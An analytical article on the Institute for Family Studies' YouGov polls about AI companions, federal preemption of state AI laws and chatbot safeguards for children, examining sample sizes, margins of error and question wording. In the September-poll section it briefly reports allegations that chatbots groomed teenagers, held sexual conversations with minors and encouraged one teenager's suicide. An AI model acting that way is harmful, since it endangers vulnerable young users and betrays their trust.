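# The Institute for Family Studies and YouGov polls on AI, children and chatbots in 2025

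## The institute, its pollster and its first survey on AI companions

In 2025 the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a socially conservative American think tank, ran three polls about artificial intelligence with the polling company YouGov. Two of them, in June and November, asked voters whether Congress should block states from regulating AI. The third, in September, was about chatbots and children. Republican leaders in Congress, backed by the White House, wanted preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The polls on state laws stood out because IFS, which is on the same side of American politics, reported that these leaders' own voters disagreed with them. Toscano and Bailey (2025) reported in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* that in June, people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2024 opposed a ten-year block on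 state AI laws by more than 20 percentage points.

### What IFS argues for

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a nonprofit in Charlottesville, Virginia, studies and promotes marriage and family life. Its polling on AI comes from its Family First Technology Initiative. Michael Toscano directs the program and is an author of most of the IFS work on AI. The staff write research reports and model laws, and IFS credits their work on children's online safety with more than a dozen laws around the country, according to the program's page. In an IFS interview, *Putting Family First in Technology*, Toscano named a federal age-verification law with tougher enforcement as a goal.

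IFS wants legal limits on AI and wants states to be free to set them, though it does not reject the technology outright. Toscano and Bailey argue that lawmakers can protect American industry and American families at the same time. In an opinion piece of June 17, 2025, *Republicans Must Say No to the AI Regulation Moratorium*, IFS charged that the party had fallen back into "old libertarian habits of deferring to Big Tech's interests." YouGov put the question to voters the next day. One of IFS's objections was that the ten-year block, known as the AI moratorium, would void state laws on AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Several of those laws require companies to disclose that the companion is not human.

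Toscano and Stone (2026) acknowledge in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that IFS had warned against preemption several times before they wrote their questionnaire. That prior position doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to read the exact wording of each question.

### How a YouGov poll works

YouGov draws its respondents from an online panel of people who have signed up to take surveys. These people are not a cross-section of the country, so YouGov corrects for the difference in two steps. Wang and Toscano (2024) describe both steps in the appendix to *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, their brief on the first IFS survey about AI.

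YouGov first narrowed 2,384 completed interviews to 2,000, keeping the people who best matched a target population on gender, age, race and education. That target, called the sampling frame, is a statistical model of American adults under 40. YouGov built it from Census Bureau surveys, public voter files, an exit poll and academic election surveys so that it would resemble that group in politics as well as demographics.

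The second step is weighting. If young men without a degree are still scarcer among the 2,000 than in the frame, each of them counts for somewhat more than one person in the results, and members of overrepresented groups count for less. YouGov calculated these weights from propensity scores, which estimate how likely a person with given traits is to be in the sample.

The client pays for a commissioned poll and decides what to ask, while the pollster finds the respondents and weights the answers. IFS writes about the questions in these surveys as its own, so YouGov's involvement offers some assurance about the sample but very little about how the questions were worded.

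The margin of error covers only one kind of mistake, the luck of the draw in who ends up in the sample. Toscano and Bailey reported that 55% of 763 voters opposed the moratorium. The usual formula gives

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 763) ≈ 0.035

or about plus or minus 3.5 points. If a pollster drew random samples of 763 again and again, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.5 points of the true figure. (The 1.96 is the multiplier for 95%.) That puts opposition somewhere between 51.5% and 58.5%.

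Weighting widens the margin of error, because a sample in which some people count more than others holds less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. The increase varies by poll. For a survey of 1,549 adults in June 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) gave a margin of 3.5 points, where the plain formula gives 2.5. The same inflation would take the IFS margin to nearly 5 points either way, and opposition to the moratorium could then be as low as 50%. The poll therefore only barely supports the claim that a *majority* opposed it, though it clearly shows that opponents far outnumbered supporters, since only 18% were in favor. Toscano and Bailey give the sample size but no margin of error, so readers have to calculate it themselves. The margin is wider for subgroups: if about half of the 763 respondents had voted for Trump, the plain margin for Trump voters alone would be about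 5 points.

The formula does not account for other kinds of error. A loaded question skews the answers of 10,000 people as much as those of 1,000. Toscano and Stone note that the order of questions "matters greatly" and that a few respondents may not be taking a survey seriously. The formula also assumes a random sample, and an online panel is not one, so the margin for a YouGov poll is an approximation whose accuracy depends on how well the matching and weighting have worked.

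### The surveys from 2024 to 2026

| Fieldwork | Sample | Pollster | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2024 | 2,000 adults aged 18 to 39 | YouGov | AI friends and romantic partners |
| June 2025 | 763 people who voted in 2024 | YouGov | Ten-year block on state AI laws |
| September 2025 | 2,000 | YouGov | Chatbots and children |
| November 2025 | 1,000 | YouGov | Preemption in the annual defense bill |
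| December 2025 | Almost 6,200, nationwide and in six states | A company other than YouGov | AI policy and the 2026 elections |
| May 2026 | 1,000 Americans | YouGov | Safety tests for AI before release |
| Published May 2026 | 2,431 partnered adults aged 18 to 30 | Qualtrics | AI romantic companions |
| July 2026 | 2,000 parents of school-age children | YouGov | AI in schools |

The sample sizes for September and November 2025 come from a list in Toscano and Stone's brief. The same list gives 1,000 for the June poll, but Toscano and Bailey give 763. Most likely, YouGov interviewed 1,000 adults, of whom 763 had voted, but IFS does not say so. Two IFS articles, *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* and *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026), discuss the 2026 YouGov polls. In the second, IFS counts eight AI surveys of its own. The table reaches eight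 only by including the Qualtrics study, which IFS published jointly with the Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University. It leaves out other organizations' surveys that IFS only reported on its website.

### The 2024 survey: "1 in 4"

IFS began its polling on AI with a survey about companions, a year before it asked about Congress. YouGov interviewed equal numbers of Gen Z adults (18 to 27) and Millennials (28 to 39) between May 20 and June 7, 2024, and Wang and Toscano published the results that November.

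Only 1% of respondents said they already had an AI friend "designed to simulate human interaction and provide emotional support," and 10% were open to having one. Another 57% were uncomfortable with or opposed to the idea, and 32% had mixed feelings or were unsure. The question about romance went only to people who were neither married nor living with a partner. Of these, 7% were open to an AI romantic partner and 71% were uncomfortable or opposed. The 7% includes a group of under 1% whom IFS counts as already having such a partner, but the option they picked was "I'm already using an AI for companionship," which need not mean romance.

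The brief's title, "1 in 4 Young Adults Believe AI Partners Could Replace Real-life Romance," gives a much larger number. The title is accurate but easy to misread. The question was to what extent AI girlfriends and boyfriends "have the potential to replace real-life romantic relationships," with answers ranging from "not at all likely" to "very likely." Someone who finds the prospect appalling, or who has never used a chatbot, could still answer "very likely." The 25% is the share of young adults who believe AI partners could replace real-life romance, not the share who want or have one.

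The question makes even the belief hard to interpret. "Replace" could mean replacing romance for a few lonely people or for society at large. The question also had no "not sure" option, although the questions on friendship and romance both did, so respondents without a view had to pick an answer, and "somewhat likely" is an easy one to pick. The 25% evidently combines the "somewhat likely" and "very likely" answers.

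Belief in AI romance and openness to it go together to some degree. Among people who watched pornography daily, 35% thought AI could replace real-life romance, compared with 20% of those who rarely watched it. Unpartnered daily viewers were also twice as likely as those who rarely or never watched to be open to an AI romance themselves. But only a little over 10% of them were open to one, so the belief was about three times as common as the openness even in the most receptive group.

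Some of Wang and Toscano's conclusions go beyond their data. They call the 1% with an AI friend the start of a shift to a world "in which humans engage romantically with machines," but that figure comes from the question about friendship. It also represents only about 20 of 2,000 people, so a few careless answers could affect it. They treat the large unsure group as possible future users, though those people could just as well decide against it. They also conclude that young adults with less education or lower incomes are "more open" to AI romance, but the percentages they cite are shares who *disapprove*: 76% of the college-educated against 67% of the rest, and more than 80% of those earning $100,000 or more against 64% of those under $40,000. Lower disapproval in a group may only mean that more of its members are undecided.

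The brief also includes a general question about AI and society, which IFS asked again in its December 2025 survey. In 2024, 55% of these young adults chose "a big threat" or "concerning" and 45% chose "intriguing" or "exciting." Men were nearly twice as likely as women to call AI exciting, 20% to 11%.

### Family background

In *Young Adults From Intact Families Are Less Comfortable With AI Relationships*, IFS reanalyzed the same interviews by respondents' family background. The paper came out after November 2024, since it refers to that month's brief. IFS counted a family as intact if the respondent's parents were married when the respondent was 16. Of young adults from intact families, 61% opposed AI friendships, compared with 52% of the others. For AI romance, again among the unpartnered only, the figures were 75% and 66%.

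A nine-point gap in a sample of this size is probably more than chance. But IFS had expected young adults from intact families to be the least *open* to AI relationships, and it reports that they were not. Openness was about equally rare in both groups, which differed in how many people opposed the idea and how many were unsure.

IFS suggests that growing up with two married parents gets children used to "concrete presence" and so makes them more resistant to artificial intimacy. The survey cannot test this, because parents who stay married differ from those who do not in income, education, religion and politics, and any of these could shape a grown child's view of chatbots. Disapproval of AI romance also rose with education and income in the same survey, which is direct evidence of the problem. Education and income made little difference to views on AI friendship, but conservatives opposed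 it more often than liberals. IFS compares the two groups' raw percentages without adjusting for these differences. To get closer to a cause, it would at least have to compare people of similar income, education and politics whose parents did and did not stay together. IFS itself says only that the link "invites further inquiry."

### The "Secret Soulmates" study

The institute's next large survey on companions gave far higher numbers. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. It found that 15% often chatted with an AI companion that "acts like a committed romantic partner," and another 34% had tried it.

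This 15% does not show growth from the 1% in 2024, because the newer survey covered a narrower age range and excluded single people, and the earlier figure concerned AI friends. The pollster also changed. Qualtrics recruited from existing online panels with quotas for sex, region and race, and the researchers screened out bots and inattentive respondents. They describe no weighting afterwards, although the final sample was 59% female and 11% Hispanic, against quotas of 52% and 18%. "Often" was the top of a four-point scale that started at "never." The researchers believe it means at least monthly, and they cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of 18-to-28-year-olds reported using an AI girlfriend or boyfriend that frequently.

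Secrecy is also less common than the title implies. Deseret News (2026) reported on May 19, 2026, that 1 in 7 partnered young adults have a "secret and frequent" attachment to a chatbot, but only 30% of the frequent users, or between 4% and 5% of the whole sample, said their partner knew nothing about it. Another 25% said their partner knew in part. Some figures also differ within the report. The share of regular users who find it easier to talk about feelings with the AI than with real people is 68% in the executive summary and 88% in the main text.

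*Simulated Soulmates*, an article the researchers wrote for IFS, compares frequent users' relationships with everyone else's. Regular users were 46% less likely to have a stable relationship and 40% less likely to have good communication. They also reported higher satisfaction, which the researchers attribute to a "false and temporary sense of happiness," though this is a guess. All the answers come from a single survey, and the researchers acknowledge in the report that unhappiness in a relationship may be a cause of chatbot use as well as a result. Even so, one of the report's headings reads "Secret soulmates decrease the stability of real-life relationships." The two institutes' press release, which Utah Policy carried, included the findings on stability and communication but left out the one on satisfaction.

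## Two polls on blocking state AI laws, June and November 2025

IFS polled voters twice on blocking state AI laws, first when Republicans put the measure in a budget bill and again when they tried to attach it to the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed. IFS reported each time that voters opposed the idea by 3 to 1.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican tax and spending package, by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. About 450 words of it dealt with AI. Under the bill, states could not enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems for ten years, except for laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that carried criminal penalties. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, wrote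 on June 3 that she would have voted no had she known about the AI provision, as Tuquero (2025) reported for PolitiFact.

The Senate needed a different text because its Byrd Rule bars a budget bill of this kind from carrying provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a funding condition, under which states that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband grants would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers who analyzed the draft, thought a court would most likely apply the condition to the whole $42.45 billion broadband program. The committee said the condition would not apply that broadly, and the Senate's parliamentarian then let the provision through, according to Reason.

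Cruz argued that a "50-state patchwork" of rules would drive AI development abroad and cause the United States to lose the race with China. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and more than a hundred other business groups argued that because companies prefer to sell one product nationwide, a strict law in one state can limit the products available in states that chose not to regulate. They also said that small firms were the least able to cope with conflicting rules, and that a pause would give Congress time to write national rules.

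Opponents included 260 state lawmakers, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Some objected on states' rights grounds. "Let the states experiment," said Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican. Others, including IFS, worried mainly about children. Toscano and Bailey cited a Utah law that keeps mental health chatbots from advertising to their users, and state bans on AI-generated pornographic deepfakes. But the House text exempted criminal laws, so at least some of the deepfake bans would probably have survived.

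### The June poll

On June 18, while the Senate was still negotiating, YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported or opposed "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years." They could support or oppose it strongly or somewhat, or answer "not sure." Of all respondents, 55% opposed the legislation, 18% supported it and 27% were unsure. Opponents also felt more strongly, with 36% of all respondents strongly opposed and 7% strongly in favor.

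Among Trump voters, 44% were opposed, 23% in favor and 33% unsure, according to the charts in Toscano and Bailey's press release. Harris voters were opposed by 65% to 14%. Opposition was highest among voters under 35, at 70%, and fell to 45% among those over 65.

Opposition to the moratorium rose with family income, from 49% of voters under $50,000 to 56% in the middle bracket and 67% at $120,000 or more. Support stayed between 18% and 20% in all three brackets, so the rise in opposition was matched by a large fall in the share of voters who were unsure.

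Toscano and Bailey write that Americans were "unaware" of the provision when the House passed it. If so, some respondents probably first heard of it in the poll question. The question also described the House's outright ban, but senators that week were considering a version that instead set a condition on broadband money.

### The 99–1 vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, reached a compromise with Cruz at the end of June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding*, the deal shortened the moratorium to five years and let states keep laws on children's online safety and on people's names and likenesses if those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. More than 130 organizations warned in a letter that this condition could still void child-safety laws. The letter appears to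 have prompted Blackburn to abandon the deal, according to IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*.

Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to strip the moratorium from the bill, which Trump signed on July 4. The tally exaggerates how many senators objected to preemption, though IFS later called the vote an "overwhelming" defeat. By then, senators had nothing to gain from defending the moratorium. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) notes that Cruz himself urged colleagues to remove the provision once the deal had collapsed. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against, and he was opposing every amendment on principle, according to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

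### The November poll

In the week of November 17, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders were considering preemption again, this time in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill. By that Friday, IFS had published a new YouGov poll that asked whether people favored or opposed using a military spending bill to pass a provision that "would block states from regulating artificial intelligence." *Poll: Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1*, the IFS article on the results, gives figures close to those from June.

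| Group | June: opposed / in favor / unsure | November: opposed / in favor / unsure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55% / 18% / 27% | 57% / 19% / 24% |
| Trump voters | 44% / 23% / 33% | 43% / 25% / 32% |
| Harris voters | 65% / 14% / 20% | 70% / 14% / 16% |
| Ages 18 to 34 | 70% / under 10% / over 20% | 61% / 22% / 17% |

IFS wanted to know whether voters had changed their minds and concluded that they had not. That is plausible, but the two questions differed. The November question dropped the ten-year limit and tied the measure to the military bill. People who supported blocking state AI laws but disliked adding unrelated measures to defense bills could have answered "oppose," and there is no way to tell how many did. YouGov also could not describe the actual proposal, because Republican leaders had not published a text.

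Voters under 35 were the exception to this stability. IFS notes that they were again the most opposed, but not that the ratio of opponents to supporters fell from more than 7 to 1 to less than 3 to 1. IFS does not give the number of respondents in each age group. If each poll included 150 to 250 voters under 35, chance could explain the fall in opposition, but it is a less likely explanation for support more than doubling.

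IFS also published less about the method this time. Its article gives no sample size or interview dates, and its press release, *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025), offers the methodology only "upon request." IFS calls the respondents both "Americans" and "voters." They were probably mostly voters, because the results for Trump and Harris voters average almost exactly to the overall figures.

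### How far "3 to 1" goes

The headline ratio of about 3 to 1 holds for the whole sample in both polls, at 55 to 18 in June and 57 to 19 in November. Among Trump voters, the ratio was 1.9 to 1 in June and 1.7 to 1 in November. The overall ratio is higher because Harris voters were at 4.6 to 1 in June and 5 to 1 in November.

IFS's November article includes highlights, which are short summaries for readers to share. One says that "majorities across parties, ages, and income levels" reject preemption, and another refers to "majorities in every demographic group." But the same article puts opposition among Trump voters at 43%, a plurality. Opponents are a majority of Trump voters, at 63%, only if the third who were unsure are excluded.

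Still, the lead among Trump voters is too large to be a fluke of sampling. A lead has a wider margin of error than a single percentage, because each person who switches sides changes it twice, once by leaving one camp and once by joining the other. For opposition *p*, support *q* and *n* respondents, the margin on the lead is

1.96 × √((p + q − (p − q)²) ÷ n)

If half of the 763 voters in June had backed Trump, the poll included about 380 Trump voters, and the margin of error on the lead is about 8 points. Increasing it by 40% to allow for weighting, as in the Economist/YouGov survey, makes it 11 points, so the June lead of 21 points could be anywhere from 10 to 32. Assuming 400 Trump voters in November, the margin is the same, and the lead of 18 points could be anywhere from 7 to 29. Both ranges are above zero, but the drop from 21 to 18 points is too small to distinguish from sampling error.

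Wording is a bigger source of doubt. Neither question gave arguments for preemption, such as China or the patchwork of state laws, or arguments against it, so the questions were not slanted in the way that many advocacy polls are. But "block states from regulating" describes only what Congress would take away. Supporters of preemption usually say that national rules should replace the state ones. Neither poll offered that trade, although no such rules were under consideration in June or November. Toscano accepts that the trade matters. In American Thinker's *Deciding our AI Future*, published during the defense bill fight, Toscano wrote that both sides want a federal standard, and that opponents of preemption would give up some state powers in return for stronger federal rules.

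### What other sponsors found

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had polled on the moratorium three weeks before IFS. It was also not neutral, having led 77 organizations that month in asking Congress to reject the ban. Its pollster, Echelon Insights, surveyed 1,022 voters and found that 59% opposed putting a ten-year preemption of state AI rules in the budget bill (Common Sense Media, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*, 2025). Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%, a 19-point margin very close to the one IFS found among Trump voters.

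Other items in the Common Sense Media poll were argumentative. For example, 81% of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade." On the plainer question about the budget bill, opposition was only 4 points higher than in the IFS poll, which asked a more neutral question. The similar results suggest that a child-safety sponsor wasn't manufacturing the opposition. The most useful figure from Common Sense Media may be that 73% wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

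Industry polling seems to contradict these results. TechNet, a lobbying network of technology executives, hired Morning Consult to survey 2,065 registered voters on June 3 and 4. In TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), 71% preferred "a single national development policy" on AI and 29% preferred "50 individual states mandating their own development policies." When the same people answered again later in the interview, they split 76% to 24%. Morning Consult repeated the poll with 1,978 voters on November 22–24, just after the second IFS poll. The results in TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) were 71% to 29%, then 75% to 25%.

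This was a forced choice: respondents had to pick one of two options "even if neither is exactly right." They could not say "both" or "not sure," although both answers were popular when other pollsters allowed them. Before choosing, they had also answered questions about China winning the AI race. Between the two rounds, they read several statements in favor of a national standard, such as that keeping up with 50 sets of laws would hurt small companies. One question also said that some people think federal regulation is too slow and want states to lead. Answers shifted by only 4 or 5 points between rounds, so most of the 71% came from the forced choice itself.

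| Poll | What respondents chose between | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, May 2025 | Supporting or opposing a ten-year ban in the budget bill | 59% opposed |
| TechNet, June 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |
| IFS, June 2025 | Supporting or opposing Congress blocking state rules for ten years | 55% opposed, 18% in favor |
| IFS, November 2025 | Supporting or opposing preemption in a military bill | 57% opposed, 19% in favor |
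| TechNet, November 2025 | One national policy or 50 state policies | 71% national, 29% state |

The two sets of results are compatible, because a voter can want one national policy and still object to Congress blocking state laws before that policy exists. The IFS results therefore aren't evidence that voters oppose a national standard. TechNet's chief executive, Linda Moore, cited the 76% while Congress was debating whether to pause state laws. But TechNet hadn't asked voters about pausing state laws before a national policy was in place, so the figure isn't evidence that they support doing so.

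### Who used the IFS polls, and whether they moved votes

On June 25, the day IFS released the June poll, the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, cited it in a list of reasons why conservatives hated the moratorium. Under "The public hates it," the group quoted IFS on the 20-point gap among Trump voters but left out that a third of them were unsure.

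*10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, a page on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, quotes the same IFS article's passage on deepfake laws but none of its poll numbers. The page is evidently the work of the committee's Democratic minority under Maria Cantwell. These Democrats apparently valued the conservative family institute's support and argument more than its polling.

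The November poll reached a wider audience. NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* reported the 3-to-1 margin and called IFS "conservative-leaning." In *American Thinker*, Toscano called the 43% to 25% result among Trump voters "overwhelming opposition," which overstates it, since 32% were undecided. Toscano also wrote that IFS had polled preemption three times. That count includes the September question, which set preemption against child safety and so measured something different.

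There is no direct evidence that any of these polls changed a vote in Congress. Much of the Republican resistance was older than the June poll and had other causes. Republican senators thought their states had valuable AI laws and worried about losing broadband grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) credits a "relentless campaign" by conservative governors, lawmakers, think tanks and social groups, in which the activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show to ask viewers to call their senators. IFS was part of that campaign, but its polling was only one of its contributions. Blackburn's statement on dropping the deal was about protecting "kids, creators, and conservatives" and did not mention public opinion.

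Polls may have had an indirect effect by making preemption look politically risky. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argues that AI's growing unpopularity will make politicians more nervous about giving its makers a free pass. But Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws within five months of the June poll. In November, IFS complained that Congress and the White House kept pushing preemption despite knowing how unpopular it was, which suggests its polling had not persuaded them.

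The second attempt ended on December 2, when Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). More than 290 state lawmakers had written to Congress against preemption, along with faith leaders and unions, according to *AI law preemption dropped from NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which had also campaigned against it.

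### Preemption since December 2025

After failing to get a law, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws also lost access to part of their broadband money, a penalty similar to Cruz's condition. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center makes the main objection, that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The public may not have wanted a president to decide either. In TechNet's November poll, 49% wanted Congress to make decisions about AI laws and 17% wanted the president to.

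The administration kept trying to block state AI laws in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Other states kept legislating, and in July Illinois enacted an AI safety law that an Anthropic official called the strongest yet, as GBH's *Most Mass voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) reported.

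The leading bill in Congress is now narrower and bipartisan. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act would bar states from putting new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would still let states protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Neither IFS question describes a compromise like this, so the 3-to-1 margin is a poor guide to how voters would judge it.

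As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think a federal standard is possible.

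## The September 2025 poll on chatbots and children

In September 2025, between its June and November polls on state AI laws, IFS ran a poll on chatbots and children. YouGov asked 2,000 voting-age Americans four questions about AI companies, and about 90% gave the answer IFS favored on each. Toscano and IFS research fellow Ken Burchfiel published the results in *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin* and called them "a mandate."

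### Two deaths and a Senate hearing

Toscano and Burchfiel discuss the poll alongside the suicides of two teenagers. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died on February 28, 2024. They write that a chatbot had "seduced" him and that he took his own life to "come home right now" and be with it. They also write that OpenAI's ChatGPT "conspired" with 16-year-old Adam Raine in planning his suicide.

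Parents made similar charges at a hearing that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held shortly before IFS published the poll. Three of them testified that chatbots had groomed their children and led them to harm themselves, as Toscano and Jared Hayden, an IFS policy analyst, wrote in Deseret News. Cause is hard to establish in any suicide, and a record of what a chatbot wrote is not enough to determine whether a child would have lived without it.

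IFS also pointed to a Reuters investigation of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. IFS said the rules let the chatbots act romantically with minors and called it "acceptable to describe a child in terms that evidence their attractiveness." Meta then announced tighter limits on its chatbots' conversations with teenagers, according to Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, a repost of a National Review article. OpenAI and Character.AI, the company whose chatbot Setzer used, also announced new protections for teenagers.

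The bill IFS mentioned was the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act, from Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican. It would require age verification and a parent's consent before a child could use a chatbot. Officials on the other side saw China as the main problem and wanted to "let the private sector cook," as one in the White House put it. IFS wanted to know which of these priorities the public shared.

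### Four results near 90%

Three of the questions asked respondents whether they agreed or disagreed, strongly or somewhat, with a statement. One statement was that companies "should be PROHIBITED from deploying AI chatbots that engage in sexual conversations with minors." Another was that families should have a right to sue when an AI company's products contributed to a child's addiction, psychosis, sexual exploitation, suicide or similar harm. The last was that AI companies should have a legal duty to act in their users' best interests, as doctors and lawyers do for patients and clients. IFS calls this a duty of loyalty.

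The remaining question asked whether "a higher priority for Congress right now" should be preventing states from passing AI laws "that could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or setting guardrails "to protect children from AI-related harms such as addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide." YouGov showed the two options in random order.

| Position | All | Trump voters | Harris voters | Gave no opinion |
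|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors | 91% | 96% | 93% | 3 people |
| Give families the right to sue | 90% | 88% | 95% | 2 people |
| Impose a duty of loyalty | 90% | 92% | 93% | 4 people |
| Put guardrails for children ahead of stopping state AI laws | 90% | 89% | 95% | 2 people |

IFS excluded the few people without an opinion from its percentages. The 91% figure comes from the National Review article, while IFS gives the overall result on that question only as 9 to 1.

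For a 90% result among 2,000 people, the margin of sampling error is about 1.3 points, or roughly 2 after allowing for weighting, which is too small to matter much here. Not all the respondents were voters, although Toscano and Hayden call them "American voters" in Deseret News. On sexual chatbots, Trump voters and Harris voters both agreed more often than the sample as a whole, which is possible only if many respondents had voted for neither candidate and agreed less often. If a third of the sample had voted for neither, about 84% of that group agreed.

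The other breakdowns are just as uniform. No age group, income bracket or voter group for which IFS gives a figure fell below 88% on any question. In June, by contrast, the youngest and oldest voters were 25 points apart in their opposition to the moratorium.

### Children or tech companies

The priority question, like TechNet's question about national and state policies, did not offer "both" or "neither" as answers. But Congress can protect children and override state AI laws in the same bill. In June 2026, the White House and Republican senators were negotiating a package that would do both, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

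The wording also made the choice easier. The guardrails option mentioned addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide. The option about state laws mentioned a burden on tech companies and slower growth in their industry, which are problems for businesses rather than families. That option left out China, even though Toscano and Burchfiel describe China as the main concern of people who hold this view. The question also mentioned no drawbacks of guardrails, such as having to show identification to use a chatbot.

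The order of the questions may also have contributed to this result. The IFS appendix lists the priority question directly after the one about sexual conversations with minors. If YouGov asked them in that order, respondents had just been thinking about chatbots having sexual conversations with children when they answered the priority question.

A comparison with the June poll suggests that the question's format mattered a lot. In June, 44% of Trump voters opposed blocking state AI laws, 33% were unsure and 23% were in favor. In September, 89% put guardrails first and 11% put stopping state laws first. If everyone who was opposed or unsure in June would have chosen guardrails, they account for 77 points of the 89, and the other 12 must have come from people who supported preemption but thought protecting children was more urgent. So only about half of the 89% would have opposed preemption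 if YouGov had asked about it alone. The two polls had different samples, and some opinions may have changed over the summer, but the November figures give much the same answer.

The Institute for Family Studies concluded from the September results that voters "clearly do not want Congress blocking states." The priority question cannot show that, because voters can rank one goal below another without opposing it. The June poll is better evidence for the claim, though its margin was 3 to 1 rather than 9 to 1.

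IFS staff later described the question in ways that made it unclear what respondents had been asked. Early in their Deseret News article, Toscano and Hayden say that the public wants Congress to protect children "before preempting the power of states." Further down, they describe the choice as one between protecting children and "fostering tech-industry growth," without mentioning state laws. The National Review article used this second version. Yet in his American Thinker article, Toscano counts the same question as a poll on preemption.

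### Where the undecided went

About a quarter of respondents were unsure in each of the polls on blocking state AI laws. In September, only 2 of 2,000 respondents said they didn't know which priority Congress should put first, whereas about 540 would have said so if the same share had been unsure as in June.

The difference may arise because child safety is an easier subject than the division of power between Congress and the states, or because the September questions gave undecided people no obvious answer to choose. For the three agree-or-disagree questions, IFS lists four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree," without a "no opinion" option. A few respondents registered no opinion anyway, and IFS does not explain how.

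YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 adult citizens, helps to separate the two. Respondents could answer "don't know" when YouGov asked what AI tools should be allowed to do. Only 5% chose that answer for generating sexually explicit content of children, compared with 26% for giving personalized legal advice. When YouGov asked whether parents should let their children use AI tools, 29% were not sure.

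Few people are undecided about sexualizing children, so the lack of an option for undecided respondents probably made little difference to the question on sexual chatbots. But it is unlikely that only 4 people in 2,000 had no view on whether AI companies should owe their users the kind of duty a lawyer owes a client, because most respondents had probably never thought about it. Some of the 90% who agreed were giving a first reaction, and it is impossible to tell from the poll how many.

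### Agreeing with a statement

Asking people whether they agree with a statement tends to raise agreement, because people who are in a hurry, have no view or want to be polite say yes more often than no. Survey researchers call this habit acquiescence. People also accept an argument more easily when they haven't heard the other side. Agreeing with any of the three IFS statements meant wanting more regulation, so any such effect pushed the results toward support for regulation. A pollster can check for this by giving half the sample the opposite statement, for instance that families should *not* have a right to sue, but IFS gave everyone the same version.

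People's tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain most of a 90% result. If one respondent in ten agreed only out of habit, real support would still be about 80%. The extent of the assumptions built into the statements is a more serious problem.

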